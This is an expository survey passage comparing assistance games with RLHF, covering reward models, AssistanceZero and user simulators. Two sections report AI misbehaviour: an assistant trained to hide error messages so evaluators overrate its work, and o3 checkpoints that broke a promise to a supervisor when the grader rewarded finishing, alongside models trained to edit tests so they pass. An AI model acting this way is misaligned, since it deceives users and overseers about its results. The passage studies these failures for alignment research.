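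The pragmatic robot expects a user who wants B to start on top, because that removes any doubt about the goal. A side placement must then mean A. If the user reasons perfectly in this way, the robot becomes certain and builds the right shape every time. It learns less from imperfect users. Under the paper's formulas, when the literal robot in step 2 has a rationality parameter of 1, the pragmatic robot's probability of A rises to about 0.71 for a user with β = 5, but only to about 0.31 for a user with β = 1, so in the second case it still builds B.

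The paper argues that pragmatic robots give users more control even if their user model is inaccurate. That is true for someone who wants A, but the pragmatic robot misreads half of the users who want B and are not trying to signal anything, because they place a block at the side. If nobody is signalling, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal robot, which always builds B. Milli and Dragan identified the same risk when they compared literal and pragmatic robots. The block-building test had only two goals and no human participants, so it does not show how real users would behave.

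### When every message is informative

Users often give hints throughout a conversation, which might make planning easier. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved a result of this kind for POMDPs that are *γ-observable*. This means that, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the hidden state,

‖predicted observations under b − predicted observations under b′‖ ≥ γ·‖b − b′‖

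where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences in probability. In other words, different beliefs must lead to noticeably different expectations about the next observation. The condition places no restriction on how actions change the world.

Under this condition, a decision-maker gradually stops depending on its older information. If it threw away its belief and started again from complete ignorance, a limited number of new observations would bring it close to the belief it would otherwise have held. A policy that uses only a short window of recent observations can therefore come within ε of the optimum. For n steps, S hidden states, A actions and O possible observations, the planning time is

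n·(O·A)^(C·ln(S·n/ε)/γ⁴)

where C is a constant. Such a time is *quasi-polynomial*, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also show that a fully polynomial algorithm would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles.

In the letter example, if the remark about sounding rude could appear at every step with the same probabilities as before (0.1 and 0.6), γ would be 0.5 and the condition would hold. But the guarantee would have no practical use. For a ten-step conversation with two possible observations and three actions, getting within 0.1 of the optimum would take more than 10⁶⁶ operations even if C were 1, while trying all possible histories would take about 60 million.

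The condition is also stricter than requiring that every intent produce a different distribution of messages. Suppose a third group of users wants the letter shortened, and 35% of them make the remark. An assistant that considers proofreading and rewriting equally likely expects the remark 35% of the time, as does one that is certain the user wants a shorter letter. The two beliefs lead to the same probabilities for the next message, so γ is zero. More generally, the condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

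This is less of a problem when the intent is fixed, because evidence accumulates. If remarks are independent given the intent, two in a row have a probability of 0.185 under the first belief and 0.1225 under the second. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace γ-observability with a condition on pairs of intents. Whatever the assistant does, any two of the L possible intents must give next-step probabilities that differ by at least δ, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. About 2·ln(L/ε)/δ² steps are then enough to identify the intent with error probability at most ε. The paper's algorithm plans exhaustively for those steps, then acts as if the most likely intent were certain. Its run time grows exponentially with the number of these steps, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable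 if the exponential time hypothesis is true.

With the two original intents, δ is 0.5, and reducing the error to 1% takes a little over 40 steps. Adding the users who want a shorter letter lowers δ to 0.25 and raises the number of steps to about 180. Most requests to fix a letter end much sooner, and the algorithm then plans the whole conversation exhaustively.

Neither theorem covers the assistance game directly, because both assume that the decision-maker can calculate its reward from what it observes, without knowing θ. Chen and colleagues note that rewards of 0 or 1 can depend on the hidden intent if the decision-maker sees each reward as it arrives. This would suit an assistant whose user rates every step. Without such ratings, the assistant could still identify the intent in the same way, because identifying it depends only on how users behave, but the guarantee for its plan would need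 a new proof.

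## How standard chatbot training treats uncertain preferences

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also start out not knowing what people want, but they resolve this uncertainty before anyone uses the chatbot, by fitting one reward model to annotators' comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of assistance. RLHF belongs to the type that Shah and colleagues called reward learning, in which all communication comes before any action.

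### From comparisons to a single score

The standard assumption about annotators is the *Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers y:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. Developers adjust the reward model r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over those choices. If 88% of annotators prefer a brief answer to a thorough one, the best-fitting reward model scores the brief answer 2 points higher.

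The chatbot's policy π then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage. The second term penalises the chatbot for moving away from π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Suppose π₀ gives brief and thorough answers equally often. The trained chatbot is then brief 88% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.25. Neither setting helps the users who want detail, because even with λ = 1 the thorough answers go to 12% of users at random.

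### What drops out of the game

Fitting a reward model replaces the assistant's belief about what people want with a single estimate. A split of 88 to 12 in favor of brevity could mean that every annotator mildly prefers brevity and chooses the detailed answer by mistake 12% of the time. It could also mean that 88% firmly want brevity and 12% firmly want detail. In the first case the chatbot should always be brief, and in the second it should find out which kind of answer the user wants. Both cases produce the same 2-point difference in reward, so the reward model does not distinguish between them.

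Annotators who rate one reply at a time don't see how the conversation would continue. In the letter example, asking first was the best choice, but an annotator would compare only a corrected letter with a question. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages chatbots from asking or hedging. Training on whole conversations is meant to address this problem.

In standard training, the user is also no longer a player. In the game, the person who knows θ acts alongside the assistant and can adapt to it. Annotators supply data from outside the game, need not be the people the chatbot will serve, and finish their work before the chatbot answers any users.

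### When annotators disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a term from voting theory for an answer's average share of wins against the other answers.

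This happens because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals its actual number of wins, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to represent any set of scores.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about Pell Grants, a US aid programme, while richer students would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of annotators are from high-income families and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But annotators prefer the answer that leaves them out in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 points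 higher and the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. An assistant that assigned a 20% probability to the student being low-income would mention them or ask about the student's income.

The reward model can misrank answers by their average value because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from such data, however much there is. Many comparisons from the same person would help show how strong their preferences are, because people choose less consistently when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that this doesn't help when annotators are unlabelled and may give only one comparison each, because nobody can then sort them into groups.

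Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose annotators compare three replies to the request to clean up the letter:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Proofread | Light edit | Light edit with a long commentary |
| 40% | Light edit | Light edit with a long commentary | Proofread |

Proofreading wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. The light edit wins 40% against proofreading and 100% against the version with commentary, so its count is 0.7 and it comes first. If the developers leave out the version with commentary, which everyone ranks below the plain light edit, proofreading wins by 60 to 40. The majority could also make proofreading win by falsely claiming to prefer the version with commentary to the plain light edit, which would lower the light edit's count to 0.4. Siththaranjan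 and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to lie in this way.

Disagreement is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value, as one would want. It becomes harmful when a minority has far more at stake in particular answers.

### Reward models that keep some uncertainty

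One repair is to make the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that y beats y′ is

Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y′)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an answer that people disagree about. The researchers tested this approach on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that spread its probability over a fixed list of scores, and rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%,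 compared with 68%.

Caution of this kind doesn't settle whom to protect, because the cautious choice depends on which option is scored as 0 for everyone. If leaving out the Pell Grants is scored as 0, mentioning them scores −1 at worst, so a cautious chatbot leaves them out. If mentioning them is scored as 0, leaving them out scores −20 at worst, so it mentions them. Annotators would make the same choices under either scoring.

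A reward model can also be uncertain because it has seen too few comparisons of some kind. This matters because the chatbot's training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as *overoptimisation*. An *ensemble* of several reward models gives a rough warning, since its members tend to disagree where data are scarce. Hahami and colleagues show that one formula covers the common ways of combining their scores:

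effective reward = −λ·log(average of exp(−r/λ))

The effective reward is the mean score when λ is very large and the lowest score when λ is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer 10 points and two give it 0, while all ten give a rival answer 7. The first answer has the higher mean, 8 compared with 7. But with λ = 5, its effective reward is 5.9, while the rival's is still 7, so the rival wins.

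The evidence for ensembles is mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautiously combining the members' scores substantially reduced overoptimisation. It also cites work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all the members came from the same language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods and found that none was consistently best, and that the language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The study measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but did not train chatbots on them.

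Computing requirements also limit the choice of method. An ensemble of five full reward models needs about five times the computation of one, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large models that are scored during training. *RewardUQ* tested its two most demanding methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. A *Bayesian last layer* needs much less computation. It uses one language model and puts a probability distribution only on the weights of the final step, which turns the model's internal summary of an answer into a score. If the summary contains 4,096 numbers, the uncertainty estimate takes about 17 million extra multiplications per answer, while a model with 4 billion parameters needs billions for every token it reads.

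Pan and colleagues train a single reward model to predict a range for each answer's score. During training, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip and one answer is long and repetitive, but the reward model wrongly gives it 20 points. This raises the average to 9, so training discourages a good answer that scored 8. Giving less weight to scores with wide ranges reduced such errors on three datasets and added negligible computation.

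Each of these methods still trains the chatbot on a single number for each answer. The resulting objective may be better, but it is still fixed, and the uncertainty is lost before anyone uses the chatbot.

Some reward models go further by including a hidden variable for each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) estimates a distribution over this variable from a few of the user's comparisons. This distribution resembles an assistant's belief about θ. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes two alternatives. One treats each user as a mixture of shared prototypes, and the other has a language model write a persona that would explain the user's past choices.

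Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine a distribution for each user with shared styles:

r_u(x, y) = Σ w_uk·φ_k(x, y)

Here φ_k scores an answer on one style, such as conciseness, and w_uk is the weight user u gives that style. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, the method predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 90.4% for a single Bradley–Terry model. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations, it predicted 61.8% correctly, compared with 60.1%. The method's probabilities improved more than its accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, which would matter to an assistant deciding whether it knows enough to act.

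Once the language model has read a new user's comparisons, calculating the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds. Methods that run a separate optimisation for each user take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, the calculation would take about ten minutes in total, compared with 23 to 32 hours for the other methods.

### Optimising the evidence

RLHF trains the chatbot to maximize a score fitted to human feedback, whereas an assistance game treats feedback only as evidence about the user's preferences θ. RLHF therefore rewards any behavior that improves the feedback, even if it leaves the user worse off.

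Lang and colleagues studied this problem when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an assistant can install software normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. The evaluator sees only a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −9 because the user doesn't know to fix it, and skipping the installation 0.

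If the log shows neither success nor an error, the evaluator cannot tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. An evaluator who considers the two equally likely values an empty log at −4.5.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, showing errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −4.5 |

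RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. An evaluator who believed that more than 5/9 of empty logs came from hidden failures would instead reward the assistant for showing errors. In the paper's simulations, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results. In *overjustification*, the assistant produces worse results to keep the evaluator from underestimating them, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that is optimal under RLHF but not in reality must show at least one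 of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

If evaluators see everything and choose by the Boltzmann formula, unlimited data from them is enough to determine the best policy. When they see less, building their beliefs into the reward model helps only partly. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, this correction found the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so comparing logs cannot show that the user values the two cases differently.

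### Training a model to follow its grader

A model might also learn to work out what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward, and then aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

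1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how often each used each style.

If the model follows the grader, its style changes with the grader's supposed preference. The training documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because models otherwise inferred one party's preferences from the other's. Training on the claims was also safer than putting them in a prompt, where a model might treat them as false or as a test.

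Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader on average, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

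Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
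|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made its honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is worse than it appears from the 9% alone.

The researchers also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

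The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Released chatbots also go through safety training, which this run left out. The experiment therefore shows that optimising a score can teach a model to pursue the score, but not how often ordinary RLHF does so.

### How much RLHF loses in practice

RLHF works for open-ended text because it avoids most of the computation that makes assistance games intractable, and because annotators can judge which of two answers is better even if they could never write down what they want.

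A single reward function can also favour different answers for different users, because its input includes the conversation so far. Suppose people who say they are worried about sounding rude usually prefer a rewrite. If annotators judge answers as those people would, the reward model will favour rewriting after that remark. The chatbot will then respond as if it had updated a belief about what the user wants, although it never calculates a probability. On this argument, a capable enough model misses only the information that isn't in the conversation.

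The PRISM result gives this some support, since an explicit distribution for each user improved accuracy by only 1.7 points. However, each person in that dataset had only 5.7 conversations on average, so there was little data to learn from.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers that human raters considered similarly good in general, but only one of which met the particular user's needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose that answer in 75.9% of cases in its best subject area. It had no information about the user, and probably did this well because personal needs partly overlap with what most people want. The reward models became less accurate when they were also given the user's past questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate program first turned those questions into a list of what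 the user probably cared about.

This counts against the idea that models will make good use of context without help, although the test was difficult because most reward models are trained only on prompts and answers, so a user's history is an unfamiliar kind of input. Some models can learn to use context with suitable training. For example, Gemma 2 agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant far more often after Qiu and colleagues trained it on that assistant's recommendations. Gemma 2 had no separate module for beliefs, although the assistant it learned from had one.

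## Training an assistant against a simulated user

Developers can train an assistant by having it play the assistance game with a program acting as the user, instead of fitting a reward model to annotators' judgments. For each round, they choose a goal θ and give it to this *user simulator* but not to the assistant. Because they know θ, they can score what the assistant achieved, regardless of whether the simulated user expresses satisfaction.

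Once the simulator's behaviour is fixed, the assistant faces an assistance POMDP, which is intractable to solve exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues showed with AssistanceZero that a neural network can still learn to perform well on such a problem, even with an enormous number of possible goals.

### The Minecraft building game

In the test game, a user and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move around and place or break blocks, but only the user sees the house plan, θ. A change that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1 point, and one that takes it further away loses 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

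Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the user's plan. An assistant that sees the user mark out the edge of a foundation can dig out the middle without knowing what the user will build there, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to more reward more likely. An assistant trained with PPO easily built a house when it was given the plan. Without the plan, it built essentially nothing, and the simulated user took 203 actions, compared with 200 when building alone.

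Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, and nearly all of them are wrong, so early in training it mainly learns that building loses points and standing still does not. The shared reward also changes with the user's actions, which hides the effect of the assistant's few good moves. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both what the user is building and how to help.

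When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself and gave it extra training in placing correct ones, the share of the house it built rose to 7.2%. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by keeping the user from building.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, so it has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. The building assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on the user and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains one neural network to make four predictions from the history of the game, each through a separate output called a *head*:

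- The policy head predicts which assistant actions are promising.
- The value head predicts how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the plan.
- The user-action head predicts what the user will do next.

To choose a move, the assistant runs many simulations, a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation has four steps:

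1. Starting from the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c·π(a | h)·√N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, and π is the policy head's probability for it. N(h) counts the simulations that have chosen an action at h, N(h, a) counts those that chose a, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has seldom tried.
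2. It draws a user action from the user-action head's prediction and works out the new state of the building.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's prediction: Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)·p(θ | h′), where h′ is the history including the new actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. There the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search updates Q for every action along the way.

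The assistant then favours the action that the search tried most often. Each simulated user action is added to the history, and the goal head updates its prediction in response. The search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn from the user's next move. Shah and colleagues had objected to systems whose planner cannot foresee new information about the goal. AssistanceZero avoids this problem even though it learns its goal predictions separately.

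After each batch of games, the policy head learns to imitate the search's choices. The other heads learn from the true plan, the user's actual moves and the reward that followed.

The assistant trained this way built 27% of the house. The simulated user's actions fell from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the policy head alone was enough to run the assistant. Without the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant again built nothing useful.

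### Which simulated user to train with

These results depend on the program that plays the user. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such programs, using recordings of five people building 18 houses, half of them with an expert's help. Two programs learned only to maximize reward, one of them approximating a Boltzmann-rational user. Three imitated the recordings. The other three combined imitation with tree search to find moves that earn reward and that a person would be likely to make.

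The table lists the best program of each kind, except for reward-maximisers, where it lists both. A lower prediction error means the program gave higher probabilities to what people actually did.

| Simulated user | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
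| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximisers predicted people badly and built much too fast. Pure imitation predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell behind real builders. Adding search corrected this with little loss of accuracy. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight programs and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximisers did worst. This is practical evidence, separate from the theoretical worst case, that training with a wrong user model can make an assistant worse.

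### Building with real people

Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four, in varying order, were with no assistant, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. None of the helpers could see the plan. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human player's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

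In one video on the project page by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The user breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant breaks the rest. The assistant learned this response to corrections without being programmed to do it. The response is useful in the game because a user who breaks a block reveals something about the plan.

The imitation-trained assistant is a rather weak baseline. Although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, it learned from 10,000 simulated games and then from only nine recordings of the expert helping someone. They did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which would be hard to use here because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and an annotator could hardly judge whether a step to the left is better than a step up. The study therefore supports assistance games over imitation,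 but not over RLHF, the method that chatbot developers rely on.

### Why so many goals were manageable

The goal head describes the assistant's whole belief with ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, instead of listing the possible houses. As in the JetBlue example, separate probabilities ignore how the parts of a goal depend on each other, but this matters less here because the players earn points for each block separately. If the assistant gives probability p to a wooden block at an empty location, placing one there earns 2p − 1 points on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like. Considering only that step, the assistant should place the block if p is above one half.

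The network also recalculates all 11,000 probabilities after every move. It has learned regular features of houses, such as straight walls and symmetrical roofs, from the training plans, so a single correction can change its predictions for a whole row of blocks.

A conversation has few of these advantages. Nobody can score a letter word by word, because a friendly opening may suit one ending and clash with another. The value of a question often becomes clear only several messages later, and no simple rule computes it. The building game has about 20,000 possible actions, only a few of which are valid at any moment, whereas a user can type almost anything. The participants also had a blueprint, while someone who wants help with a letter may not know what the finished letter should look like. Programming comes closest to the building game, since tests divide the goal into parts that a computer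 can check.

### The same game with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by outlining how to apply their approach to chatbots. The game would be much like the conversational assistance game of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Each θ would be drawn from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. In a coding task, where θ is a set of tests, developers could hide some of the tests from the simulated user.

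As in other assistance games, the assistant would have reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive. If it fooled the simulated user into accepting bad work, a judge given the task could still score it poorly. It would also do better on hidden tests by finding bugs the user had missed.

Other researchers have built versions of most of these parts. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to consider how the rest of a conversation might go. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters.

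| Part of the outline | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | An article to write, or a coding or maths problem | An intent that a language model extracted from a real conversation |
| Simulated user | A language model told to play the user | The same, or a model trained on real users' messages |
| Reward | Match with a reference solution, a judge's score and a penalty for length | Scores from two judges that see the intent |

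Neither project includes a goal head, a user-action head or a tree search, so the language model has to form its belief about the user implicitly, as in ordinary chatbot training. Both projects use reinforcement learning algorithms similar to the one that failed in Minecraft. These algorithms can succeed with chatbots probably because a language model already gives reasonable answers before this training begins, so it does not have to discover useful actions by trying random ones.

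### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

Wu and colleagues score each reply by how well the conversation is likely to turn out. For a reply m after conversation history h, with hidden goal g, the reward is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, future messages | g)]

To estimate this average, the training program continues the conversation with a simulated user, who knows the goal, and scores the results. R adds a score for the final product to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts up to 1 point depending on how much the user has to read and write. Simulating every conversation to its end would require too much computation, so the program simulates only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

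In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumes that the user also wants punctuation and common words removed, and writes the code at once. When the judge sees only the immediate replies, it prefers this one to a reply that asks about such choices. The ranking reverses when the comparison includes the next two turns, because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

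In simulated conversations, the trained assistant, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, solved 13.0% of the coding problems and 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 9.3% and 11.0% for the untrained model. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions raised its scores to 11.0% and 12.5%, but also led it to ask unnecessary questions.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, training the assistant raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Some participants valued questions that made them think of something new, while one complained of having to repeat information.

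### Role-played users and realistic ones

The simulated user in that experiment was a language model instructed to behave like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that chatbots simulate users poorly. The paper's alternative, UserLM, was trained on the users' side of real conversations, and assistants performed worse with this more realistic user.

Suh and colleagues asked whether that realism produces better assistants. They trained copies of the same assistant, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and changed only the simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison were built on one 14-billion-parameter model. Three role-played a user. One wrote every message, one continued from a real user's first message, and one was given randomly chosen character traits such as impatience. The fourth was trained to write users' messages using WildChat, a collection of about a million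 real chatbot conversations.

The simulated user and the two language models that judged the conversation had access to the user's intent, while the assistant had only the messages. This setup matches the assistance game, and it let the judges assess whether the assistant served the user's purpose as well as whether its replies looked good.

Each trained assistant then competed with the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks taken from real conversations, with different language models as judges:

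| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with character traits | 61.3% |
| Trained on real users | 68.4% |

More realistic role-play helped, but training the simulator on real users helped more. The advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing and editing and was not significant in maths and programming, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

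In the main test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. Both assistants replied to every message, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the realistic simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play version. Participants described its writing as more personal and more attentive to context, although some found it too long.

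Larger simulators produced better assistants only when the simulators had been trained on real users' messages. Assistants trained with such simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. When the simulator instead role-played a user with character traits, switching to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a real user, while a larger model trained on real messages captures more of how people behave.

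Testing the assistants with simulators that they had not practised with helps explain the results. The training judges scored these conversations out of 100:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with realistic users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Realistic | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Realistic, built from different conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

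The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player, so a developer who ran only that test would miss the problem. Role-played users cooperate and write clear, predictable messages, while real users withhold information, rephrase things confusingly and become frustrated. An assistant trained without such behaviour gets worse as the conversation goes on.

The table also shows that the judges' scores did not always match people's preferences. With the realistic simulator, the judges scored the assistant trained on plain role-play 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. People did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many others, which may explain part of the mismatch. Training may also have taught the assistant to please these particular judges.

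The result seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who also used role-play and found clear benefits for people. But Wu and colleagues scored the finished work against a reference solution and penalised wasted words, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges' scores. The two studies also used different base models and compared assistants in different ways. Suh and colleagues provide the better evidence about simulators, because they changed only the simulator in their experiment. Training with role-played users may still work, especially if the reward is harder to satisfy with replies that only look good.

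Simulating users from real conversations also has limits. The logs show how people wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may write differently to an assistant that asks more questions. A simulator also has to stay realistic as the assistant improves, a problem Suh and colleagues leave for future work. Finally, a language model wrote the intents by summarizing the conversations, so they are unlikely to include wishes that users never expressed.

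### Simulators that rate the assistant

Judges add a lot of computation because a large model has to read and score the conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues proposed letting the simulated user do the scoring. Before each message, their simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback. It also records whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user's reaction is praise, criticism or neither.

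Users often keep such opinions to themselves. In the WildChat data, only about 14% of the messages that followed a reply criticised it, and about 1% praised it. Someone who gets a poor answer may just rephrase the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, therefore read the conversations and wrote the private evaluations in the training data, so they are not records of what users thought.

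The simulator's ratings nevertheless correlate somewhat with real people's. On 909 conversations that people had also rated, the 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.30 for a role-playing model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

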